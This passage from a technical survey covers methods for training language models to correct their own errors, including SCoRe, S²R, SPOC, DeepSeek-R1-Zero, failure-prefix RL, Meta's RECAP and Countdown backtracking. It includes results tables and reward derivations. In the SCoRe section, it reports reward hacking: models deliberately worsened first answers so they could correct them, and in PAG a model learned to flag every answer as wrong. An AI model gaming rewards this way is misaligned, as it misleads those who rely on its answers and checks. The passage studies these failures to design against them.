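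Results are more encouraging for text diffusion models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. Such a model can blank out a token again if it turns out to be wrong. In *BackPlay* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues kept a diffusion model fixed and trained a small added component to detect its errors. For training, they took tokens the model had predicted when most of the text was still blank and inserted them into a more complete version, where mistakes are easier to spot. With an 8-billion-parameter model that filled in four tokens per step, this raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 56.2% to 67.5%. A component trained on random wrong tokens reached only 58.4%. Blanking out tokens at random reached 63.1% with more passes through the model than BackPlay needed, so extra computation does not explain the whole gain. Training on the model's own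 errors worked better than training on random ones, but random tokens are much cruder than the errors that Wu and colleagues injected.

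## SCoRe: reinforcement learning over a first and a second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own errors over pairs of complete answers. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction to correct any error, and answers again.

The model gets the same instruction, that there "might be an error" in the solution, whether its first answer is right or wrong. During training, a program checks both answers and sets the rewards. In tests, the model has to judge for itself whether its first answer needs changing.

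In one example, a SCoRe model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. In its first attempt, it correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

Kumar and colleagues report five measures:

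- accuracy at the first attempt
- accuracy at the second attempt
- the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second
- the share of problems that go from wrong to right
- the share of problems that go from right to wrong

Both shares are out of all problems, so the change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share. Before SCoRe training on mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from wrong to right on 4.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from right to wrong on 15.8%, so its accuracy fell by 11.2 points.

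### How supervised fine-tuning failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried two ways of fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own answers. STaR keeps only the examples in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, trains on them, and repeats the process. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also trained a version of each with added examples in which both answers were right.

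| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

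Every example in the plain STaR data changes the first answer, and the model trained on it spoiled even more right answers than it had before training. Adding examples in which both answers are right prevented most of this damage, but the model also fixed fewer wrong answers. The Pair-SFT model trained with the same addition neither fixed nor spoiled any answers. Plain Pair-SFT did best, mainly by leaving right answers alone, since it fixed only four more problems than the untrained model.

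Kumar and colleagues also found a distribution mismatch. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but substantially worse at correcting its own. The trained model's first attempts were about as accurate as the original model's, so harder errors probably don't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues later found a similar gap with injected errors in multiplication and Sudoku.

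A coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro supports the same conclusion. After Pair-SFT, the model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the model had to revise its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between the first and second attempts, whereas it rose by 3.0 points without Pair-SFT.

### Behavior collapse

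Training on the model's current answers removes the mismatch, but Kumar and colleagues found that it does not prevent behavior collapse, in which a model learns to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged. When they ran ordinary multi-turn RL and rewarded only the second answer, accuracy rose at both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon left most of its answers unchanged.

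A model can earn the reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can work equally well on the training problems, so the reward does not favor correction. The first attempt can improve even without a reward of its own, because the same weights produce both attempts.

A model can also easily raise its second-attempt accuracy by repeating its first answer. Always doing this would have raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6%. But once a model rarely changes its answers, it produces few successful corrections for RL to strengthen.

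### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe tries to prevent collapse by training in two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Stage I maximizes

E[r₂] − β₂ · KL(π ‖ π₀) on the first attempt

where π is the model in training and π₀ the original model. The KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so the model has to earn its reward mainly by improving the second. It also keeps up the supply of wrong first answers to practice on.

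SCoRe applies a KL penalty with weight β₁ = 0.01 to both attempts throughout training. The additional, stronger penalty on the first attempt has weight β₂ = 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code.

Stage II starts from the resulting model and rewards both answers, with a bonus for improvement:

E[r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] − β₁ · KL(π ‖ π₀) on both attempts

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The table shows the total reward before the KL penalty.

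| First answer | Second answer | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total | Total if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −α | 1 − α | −9 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | α | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In some SCoRe experiments, the model also wrote second attempts that followed first answers sampled earlier from the original model. This is a form of RL in which the model starts from a flawed attempt.

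### Why the bonus does not pay for deliberate mistakes

For any α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher total reward than two right answers. If training credited this total to both attempts, the model could increase its reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting itself.

The appendix to the SCoRe paper explains why this does not happen. RL methods use a discount factor γ to set how much of a later reward counts towards an earlier action. The credit for the first attempt is

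r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0, so the first attempt receives only r₁. A deliberate mistake loses that reward, and the bonus for fixing it goes entirely to the second attempt. With γ = 1 and α = 10, the first attempt would receive −9r₁ + 11r₂, so a correct first answer would reduce that reward. They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which still gives r₁ a positive weight of 0.2, but the model collapsed as in ordinary multi-turn RL.

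Other researchers have run into the problem in practice. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report that models made their first answer worse so that they would have something to correct. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a model checks its first answer and writes another only if it finds an error. When the researchers let reward from the second answer count towards the check, the model learned to call every answer wrong.

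With γ = 0, the bonus also has a simpler effect than the table suggests. The reward for the second attempt is

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁

By then r₁ is already settled. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so the model gains as much from keeping a right answer as from fixing a wrong one.

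In basic policy-gradient RL, subtracting an amount that does not depend on the second answer leaves the average update to that answer unchanged. On average, the bonus therefore only multiplies the weight of the second answer's reward by 11. The total reward does emphasize changes between right and wrong, as Kumar and colleagues say of the bonus, but this average update does not.

### Results on mathematics and code

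The next table compares models before and after SCoRe training. For the HumanEval results, Kumar and colleagues trained on MBPP, a different set of programming problems.

| Test | Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH500 | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
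| HumanEval | Original | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The SCoRe abstract reports a 15.6% improvement in self-correction on mathematics. This figure is the difference between two changes in accuracy, not a gain in accuracy itself. From the first attempt to the second, accuracy rose 4.4 points for the SCoRe model and fell 11.2 points for the base model. Of the 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Since the SCoRe model also had fewer wrong first answers to fix, the share it fixed was 14.5%, compared with about 10% for the base model.

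SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy by 23 points over the original model, but that model's second attempt is a poor baseline because a user could keep its first answer instead. Ordinary RL on a single attempt reached 61.8% with one answer. SCoRe reached 64.4% with two, a gain of 2.6 points, or 13 problems.

HumanEval provides better evidence of correction. The share of wrong programs that became right almost doubled, while first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from the second attempt. SCoRe also raised the success rate for repairing PaLM 2's programs to 60.6%, about the same as Pair-SFT's. The two methods differed much more when the model had to revise its own programs, as expected if the mismatch explanation is right.

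Kumar and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SCoRe and tested each version on MATH500.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Ordinary RL on a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

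Removing Stage I or the bonus lowered final accuracy by 2 to 3 points, or 9 to 15 problems, so the test is too small to tell which matters more. Ordinary single-attempt RL gave the highest first-attempt accuracy, but its model was still less accurate on the second attempt than on the first.

A second attempt also uses computation that could go into sampling more independent solutions. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, independent sampling raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using 16 of the 32 for first attempts and 16 for corrections raised it by 10.5. Beyond two attempts, accuracy rose only slightly before leveling off.

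Kumar and colleagues occasionally saw a model trained with SCoRe correct itself in the middle of an answer, although SCoRe does not directly train this. In one example, the model had to find the smallest value of an expression, and in its second attempt it concluded that none existed. It then wrote that it had made an error, tried another method, and reached the right answer, 9.

### Later tests of SCoRe

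Jiang and colleagues reimplemented SCoRe because the original code was not public, and compared it with ordinary two-attempt RL. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 63.9% at the second attempt with SCoRe and 64.0% with ordinary RL. Llama3-8B-Instruct reached 35.2% with SCoRe and 35.4% with ordinary RL. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCoRe was slightly ahead, averaging 37.4% over four benchmarks compared with 36.9%.

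With the smallest model, SCoRe made the second answer differ from the first more often, so it reduced behavior collapse without improving accuracy. PAG did somewhat better than SCoRe on all three models, at 65.2%, 36.7% and 38.3%. When the researchers made the PAG model revise every answer, it quickly collapsed. This suggests that deciding whether to revise is important to the method, as well as the extra check.

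Behavior collapse also occurs outside mathematics. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes using RL to train a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then revise that code. Under one training scheme, the model repeated its first output in 63% of samples, and its score improved by only 0.05% on average. The model learned to correct itself when several second attempts shared the same first attempt during training.

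Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe and tested how the models responded to correct and incorrect arguments against their answers. SCoRe raised the models' average first-answer scores across nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma.

Abbasloo and Cheng used a separate set of 327 questions to calculate how much of the change in final accuracy came from better decisions about when to yield. For SCoRe, this amount was −1.3 points with Qwen and +0.2 with Gemma, which is no detectable improvement. But SCoRe wasn't designed to train models to respond to a specific counterargument, and the training here was much shorter, at 250 and 100 updates compared with 3,000 for the original mathematics model.

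Two complete attempts also take up a lot of context. In tests on reasoning models, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) gave SCoRe twice the usual length limit because the second attempt has to follow the whole first attempt. Even then, many second attempts reached the limit before finishing.

### Moving both attempts into one pass

S²R and SPOC (spontaneous self-correction) put the attempts into a single output. The model writes a complete solution, checks it, and writes another if it finds an error, repeating this until a check finds none. No outside instruction interrupts the output, so this counts as correction within a single generation. But the correction comes late, because the model carries an early mistake through to a final answer before checking it.

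*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built training examples from a model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that recognizes the error, and ended each example with a right solution. Harder problems got more attempts, up to four. The fine-tuning loss included all the checks but only the last solution.

The checks in these examples do not solve the problem again. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its first answers by solving the problem again, it recognized 56.7% of the wrong ones and accepted 91.2% of the right ones. When it checked them without a new solution, it recognized 68.0% of the wrong ones and accepted 82.8% of the right ones. Checking without a new solution catches more errors, but it also makes the model retry more answers that were already right.

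After fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues used RL to strengthen the behavior. In the version that did best overall, the whole output earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A successful correction earns the same reward as a right first answer, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow a similar plan with SPOC, in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*. They also masked wrong solutions in fine-tuning, but their RL rewards each solution and each check separately. The self-correction is not entirely spontaneous, since the prompt tells the model at the start to check every solution and rewrite any it finds wrong.

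The table gives accuracy on MATH500, using the version of S²R that rewards only the final answer.

| Method | Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²R | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| S²R | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| S²R | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| SPOC | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
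| SPOC | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.8% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| SPOC | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Much of the jump from 51.0% to 81.6% is due to the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. The gains for the other models are more informative, though they still combine better first solutions with successful corrections.

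Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of SPOC's first and second solutions separately. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 59.0% of the problems right with its first solution and 61.0% after the second. Of the solutions it tried again, it fixed 18 of the 79 wrong ones and made 8 of the 29 right ones wrong. The second solution raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and made no difference for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of SPOC's improvement therefore came from better first solutions.

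Zhao and colleagues also trained the models with the same RL algorithm but without checks and second solutions. These models scored 55.2%, 74.2% and 76.6%, lower than with SPOC in each case. Practice at checking and correcting may therefore have improved the first solutions. The same possibility complicates the results from retry data.

The larger models had little chance to correct themselves because they seldom flagged their own errors. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 100 of its 115 wrong first solutions on MATH500, and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 87 of 111. The 8-billion-parameter model rejected 135 of its 205 wrong solutions, but this may partly reflect a tendency to reject answers to hard problems. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition, it rejected all of its first solutions, including the only correct one.

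## Reinforcement learning that starts from a flawed beginning

S²R and SPOC fine-tuned models on examples of correction before applying RL. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without that first step, and the model still began to re-examine its own work.

### Correction without examples

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They rewarded outputs separately for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

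They used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of outputs for each problem, 16 in this case, and output i with reward rᵢ receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If an output contains an error, a correction and the right answer, a positive advantage therefore reinforces all three. Training on outputs that contain the same error but never correct it makes the error less likely.

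While solving an equation, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. Guo and colleagues present this as the model learning to rethink. The example shows the model re-examining its work, but not necessarily correcting a mistake. Guo and colleagues leave out some lines, but the ones they print before the interruption contain no error, and the model then repeats its first steps.

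In the longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers also counted how often the model used ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. Outputs also became much longer, which could raise the counts by itself. The researchers doubled the length limit at about step 8,200.

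### How much the base model already did

DeepSeek-V3-Base had probably learned some of this behavior in pretraining. The DeepSeek researchers acknowledge that its training data included many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that, when tested on 500 math problems, the base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any RL. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but more reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

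In a separate experiment in *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" became gradually more common over 1,800 training steps. The model already showed some self-reflection and verification by step 10, which is very early for RL to have created these behaviors.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It examined 18 cases of RL applied directly to pretrained models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not take its place.

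| Model | Training stage | Accuracy on MATH500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (the exception) | RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Late pretraining | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

OLMo-3 learned the word in a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning traces, and RL then made it more common. The increase depended on the details of the RL, since the word did not become more common when Kou and colleagues applied their own version to the same base model for 400 steps.

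They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", then applied RL. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared completely. Because the solutions were correct, the word probably served no purpose in them, and the result does not show that RL would also remove real corrections.

Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3's use of the word "wait" signals an error. They gave the model partial solutions with and without an injected arithmetic error and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. RL raised its frequency after an error from 47.1% to 73.7%, but also raised the rate of false alarms after correct work from 19.9% to 25.4%. If one partial solution in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the occurrences of "wait" after RL would follow an error, compared with 21% before. The test does not measure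 whether the model then repaired the error.

Rewarding final answers can strengthen a model's existing habit of correcting itself, but it seldom introduces the habit's most familiar sign, the word "wait". The large gains without "wait" also show that RL can improve accuracy in other ways, such as by making the first attempt better.

### Rewarding a right ending after a wrong prefix

In ordinary RL, a model practices recovery only when it happens to make a mistake. A training program can give it more practice by starting its output with a wrong prefix and rewarding the model if it still reaches the right answer.

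Suppose the program starts the solution to the pen problem with "36 − 8 = 24." and the model writes 16 continuations, of which four reach the right answer, 7. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, which gives these advantages:

| Text | Source | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − 8 = 24. | Program | None | None |
| Wait, 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | Model, 4 times | 1 | +1.73 |
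| 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | Model, 12 times | 0 | −0.58 |

Leaving out some safeguards against overly large updates, training changes the model's weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | q, s, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where q is the problem, s the wrong prefix and yᵢ,ₜ token t of continuation i. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that raises a token's probability the most. The sum covers only the continuation, so the prefix affects what the model reads but receives no gradient of its own.

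In supervised fine-tuning, a loss mask also keeps the model from being trained to produce the errors. But fine-tuning on successful recoveries only makes good continuations more likely, while RL also makes bad ones less likely, such as continuing with "24 ÷ 4 = 6" after the wrong step. The model also has no incentive to make mistakes on purpose, because the program supplies the mistake and the reward depends only on the ending. SCoRe's shaped reward had to avoid creating that incentive.

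Training can still change how the model starts an answer, but only indirectly, through the shared weights.

### Prefixes from the model's own failures

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used this method to help a model learn more from problems it almost always solves. If all 16 outputs in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem that the model solves 127 times out of 128, this happens in (127/128)¹⁶ ≈ 88% of groups.

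They worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a training set of 7,500 math problems, and chose the prefixes in four steps:

1. The model answered every problem 128 times. On 2,147 problems, it was right 121 to 127 times.
2. For each of these problems, the researchers took one of the wrong answers.
3. They cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut.
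4. They kept the prefix from which the model reached the right answer closest to half the time.

These errors are on-policy, at least when training begins. The fourth step also checks that the prefix misleads the model, since the model's success rate falls from at least 94% to about 50%. At that rate, nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with 32 answers to each problem. The test problems had no prefixes.

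| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| RL on the full training set | 40.9% |
| RL on the 2,147 problems without prefixes | 40.7% |
| RL on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| RL on the 2,147 problems with failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| The same, with every wrong answer cut at half its length | 44.3% |

The comparison with the same problems without prefixes isolates the effect well, since training gained 0.1 points without the prefixes and 3.9 with them. Failure prefixes worked about as well as new problems of medium difficulty, and their small lead disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted the length limits. Failure prefixes reached 44.3% when the prefix counted towards the limit, and the medium problems reached 44.4% with a higher limit.

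Adding the training problems that the model more often got wrong reduced the score to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems soon became too easy to teach the model much.

They also repeated the procedure with new failures from the trained model, which raised the average by 0.5 points to 45.0%. That gain is too small to mean much, because they report the best of several checkpoints and don't report repeated training runs.

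Finding the failures took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes took another 1.94 billion. Cutting every wrong answer at the same point makes the second step unnecessary. Kim and colleagues estimate that stopping early on most problems would reduce the 3.32 billion to 0.64 billion.

### Recovery and its cost on correct prefixes

Kim and colleagues then tested recovery on 131 problems from MATH500. They chose problems that every model in the comparison had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once in 32 attempts. For each problem, they cut off one of the model's own wrong answers at several points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each point. They repeated the test with correct answers. The table shows the results for answers cut off at 30%.

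| Training | No prefix | Wrong answer's prefix | Right answer's prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, no prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, chosen by accuracy | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, cut at half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Every model's accuracy fell as the wrong prefixes got longer, but it fell more slowly for the two models trained on failure prefixes. At a prefix length of 30%, those two lost 6.5 and 3.3 points, while the untrained model lost 12.0. The model trained on medium problems lost 16.9 points, even though it was about as accurate as those two without a prefix, so higher accuracy alone does not improve recovery.

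Training on failure prefixes also made correct prefixes less useful. A correct prefix raised the untrained model's accuracy by 20.0 points, but raised the two trained models' accuracy by only 12.1 and 12.3 points. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off because overall accuracy still improved.

A model that only relied less on its earlier text would lose less from a wrong prefix and gain less from a right one. The model whose prefixes the researchers chose by accuracy came close to that pattern, since its loss shrank by 46% and its gain by 40%. For the other model, the loss shrank by 73% and the gain by 39%, which is better evidence that it learned to tell wrong prefixes from right ones.

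Each model continued from its own wrong answers, so the test measures recovery from on-policy errors, which many other studies do not measure. But this also meant that the models faced different prefixes. If training made the remaining errors occur later in an answer, the first 30% would more often be sound, and recovery would look better than it is. Also testing every model on the same set of prefixes would have separated improved recovery from this shift in where errors occur. The test scores only final answers, so it does not show how often the models explicitly recognized an error.

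### Flawed prefixes in safety reasoning

RECAP, a method from Meta, applies the same idea to decisions about whether to help with a request. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly a flawed beginning influences such decisions. When the reasoning of four models began with 200 words from a less safe model, their average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58.4% to 37.1%.

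They then trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model's reasoning began with up to 500 words from another model. These prefixes leaned towards helping with the harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones, so the model had to depart from them to earn a high reward. The math problems had no prefixes.

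The table compares RECAP with ordinary RL on the same requests and problems. Both used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and RECAP optimized only the tokens after the prefix.

| Test | 8B: original | 8B: ordinary RL | 8B: RECAP | 14B: original | 14B: ordinary RL | 14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same, after a flawed prefix | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
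| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| MATH500 accuracy | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

The large improvement after a flawed prefix is the least surprising result, because RECAP trains for that situation (although the test prefixes came from a different model). The third row matters more because its requests had no prefix. RECAP also made the 8-billion-parameter model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests, whereas ordinary RL made it refuse more of them. In mathematics, RECAP and ordinary RL differ only slightly, and Peng and colleagues do not claim that the prefixes caused the differences.

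Models trained with safe-reasoning prefixes did worse than models trained without prefixes. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model could earn its reward by following the safe prefix, so it never learned to change course. This control supports the view that the models benefit from practicing recovery, not just from reading extra reasoning.

The share of harmful requests that receive a prefix also matters. In a separate experiment, the researchers added prefixes to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these requests. The share of safe answers to disguised requests was 69%, 67%, 79%, 86% and 80%, respectively. They attribute the drop at 100% to a lack of practice at starting safe reasoning.

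Kim and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results when every problem had a prefix. Their model could already solve nearly all of those problems from the start, which may explain the difference.

RECAP made explicit reflection more common even without a prefix. On disguised harmful requests, RECAP-trained models reflected on their reasoning in 74.2% of answers, compared with 43.9% after ordinary RL. In one example, the model identified a request as being about a weapon part, wrote "But wait", and turned towards refusing. Practice on another model's flawed reasoning therefore seems to carry over to a model's own reasoning, unlike practice on injected errors in multiplication and Sudoku.

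The training methods differ, and so do the tasks. A model that reconsiders whether to help has often already identified the request as harmful, so it has nothing to recalculate. Some of the safety improvement may also come from better first decisions.

### Flawed prefixes in a small mathematics study

Peng and colleagues left open which flawed beginnings would be useful for training in mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried first steps, written by GPT-4o-mini, that contained either a calculation error, such as a wrong sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 problems for 150 training steps, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on 100 other problems.

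| Training | Clean problems | Problems with a flawed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| RL without flawed prefixes | 41% | 19% |
| RL with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| RL with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| RL with both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error matched ordinary RL on clean problems and scored 5 points higher after a flawed prefix. With only 100 problems, however, the difference is well within sampling noise. The standard error of an accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.3 points for 24% and 3.9 points for 19%. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is

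√(4.3² + 3.9²) = 5.8 points

A 95% confidence interval for the improvement therefore runs from about −6 to +16 points.

If both models answered the same 100 problems, comparing their results problem by problem could be more precise. But the difference would miss the usual 5% significance threshold even in the most favorable case, where the model trained on flawed prefixes solved the same 19 problems as the other model and five more. If the models were equally good, five differences would all favor the same model 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time.

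Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions, although they call the improvement substantial in their abstract. The data are also too weak to show that reasoning errors make better training material than calculation errors (a two-point difference) or that ordinary RL makes a model more vulnerable to flawed prefixes (a one-point difference). At these accuracies, a 5-point difference would need about 520 independent test problems to reach the 5% significance threshold.

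## Puzzle solvers trained to return to an earlier step

With failure prefixes and RECAP, the model has to recover while the flawed text is still in its context. In puzzles with exact rules, a program can instead delete a wrong step and return the model to the point before it, much as a search algorithm backtracks from a dead end.

### Depth-first search on a number puzzle

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Depth-first search follows one line of moves until it solves the puzzle or runs out of options. If it runs out, it returns to the latest point that still has an untried move.

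| Numbers left | Move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Continue with 7 and 8 |
| 7, 8 | 7 + 8 = 15, 8 − 7 = 1, 7 × 8 = 56 | Dead end |
| 3, 5, 7 (return) | 3 × 7 = 21 | Continue with 5 and 21 |
| 5, 21 | 5 + 21 = 26 | Solved |

The first move is a correct calculation and breaks no rule. It is wrong only because the player can't reach 26 from there, which they may not notice until later.

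A Countdown puzzle with four numbers has 6 pairs and 4 operations, so there are 24 possible first moves, then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, or 1,152 sequences in all. A short program can check every one, so solving the puzzle doesn't require a language model. Researchers use Countdown because it makes search easy to study.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote such searches out as text, including the dead ends and returns. They pretrained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached the target. The model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for a model pretrained on the same number of solutions without detours.

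No outside program guided the model, and the whole search stayed in its context. But a written-out search can try many candidates in one output, while the other model made a single attempt, so some of the gain comes from extra computation. A search with five numbers can also take 60,000 tokens, far beyond this model's limit of 4,096. To keep the searches short, Stream of Search used rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that this also made the searches less successful.

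### Self-Backtracking

In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), Yang, Zhu and colleagues avoid these long texts by deleting failed steps. Their method, Self-Backtracking, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. One of their puzzles is to reach 62 using the numbers 2, 10, 39 and 45. A correct solution is 45 − 39 = 6, 10 × 6 = 60, 2 + 60 = 62. The table shows the matching backtracking example.

| Part of the example | Text | In the loss? |
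|---|---|---|
| Partial solution | 45 − 39 = 6 | Yes |
| Wrong action | 39 + 6 = 45 | No |
| Recognition | Backtrack token | Yes |

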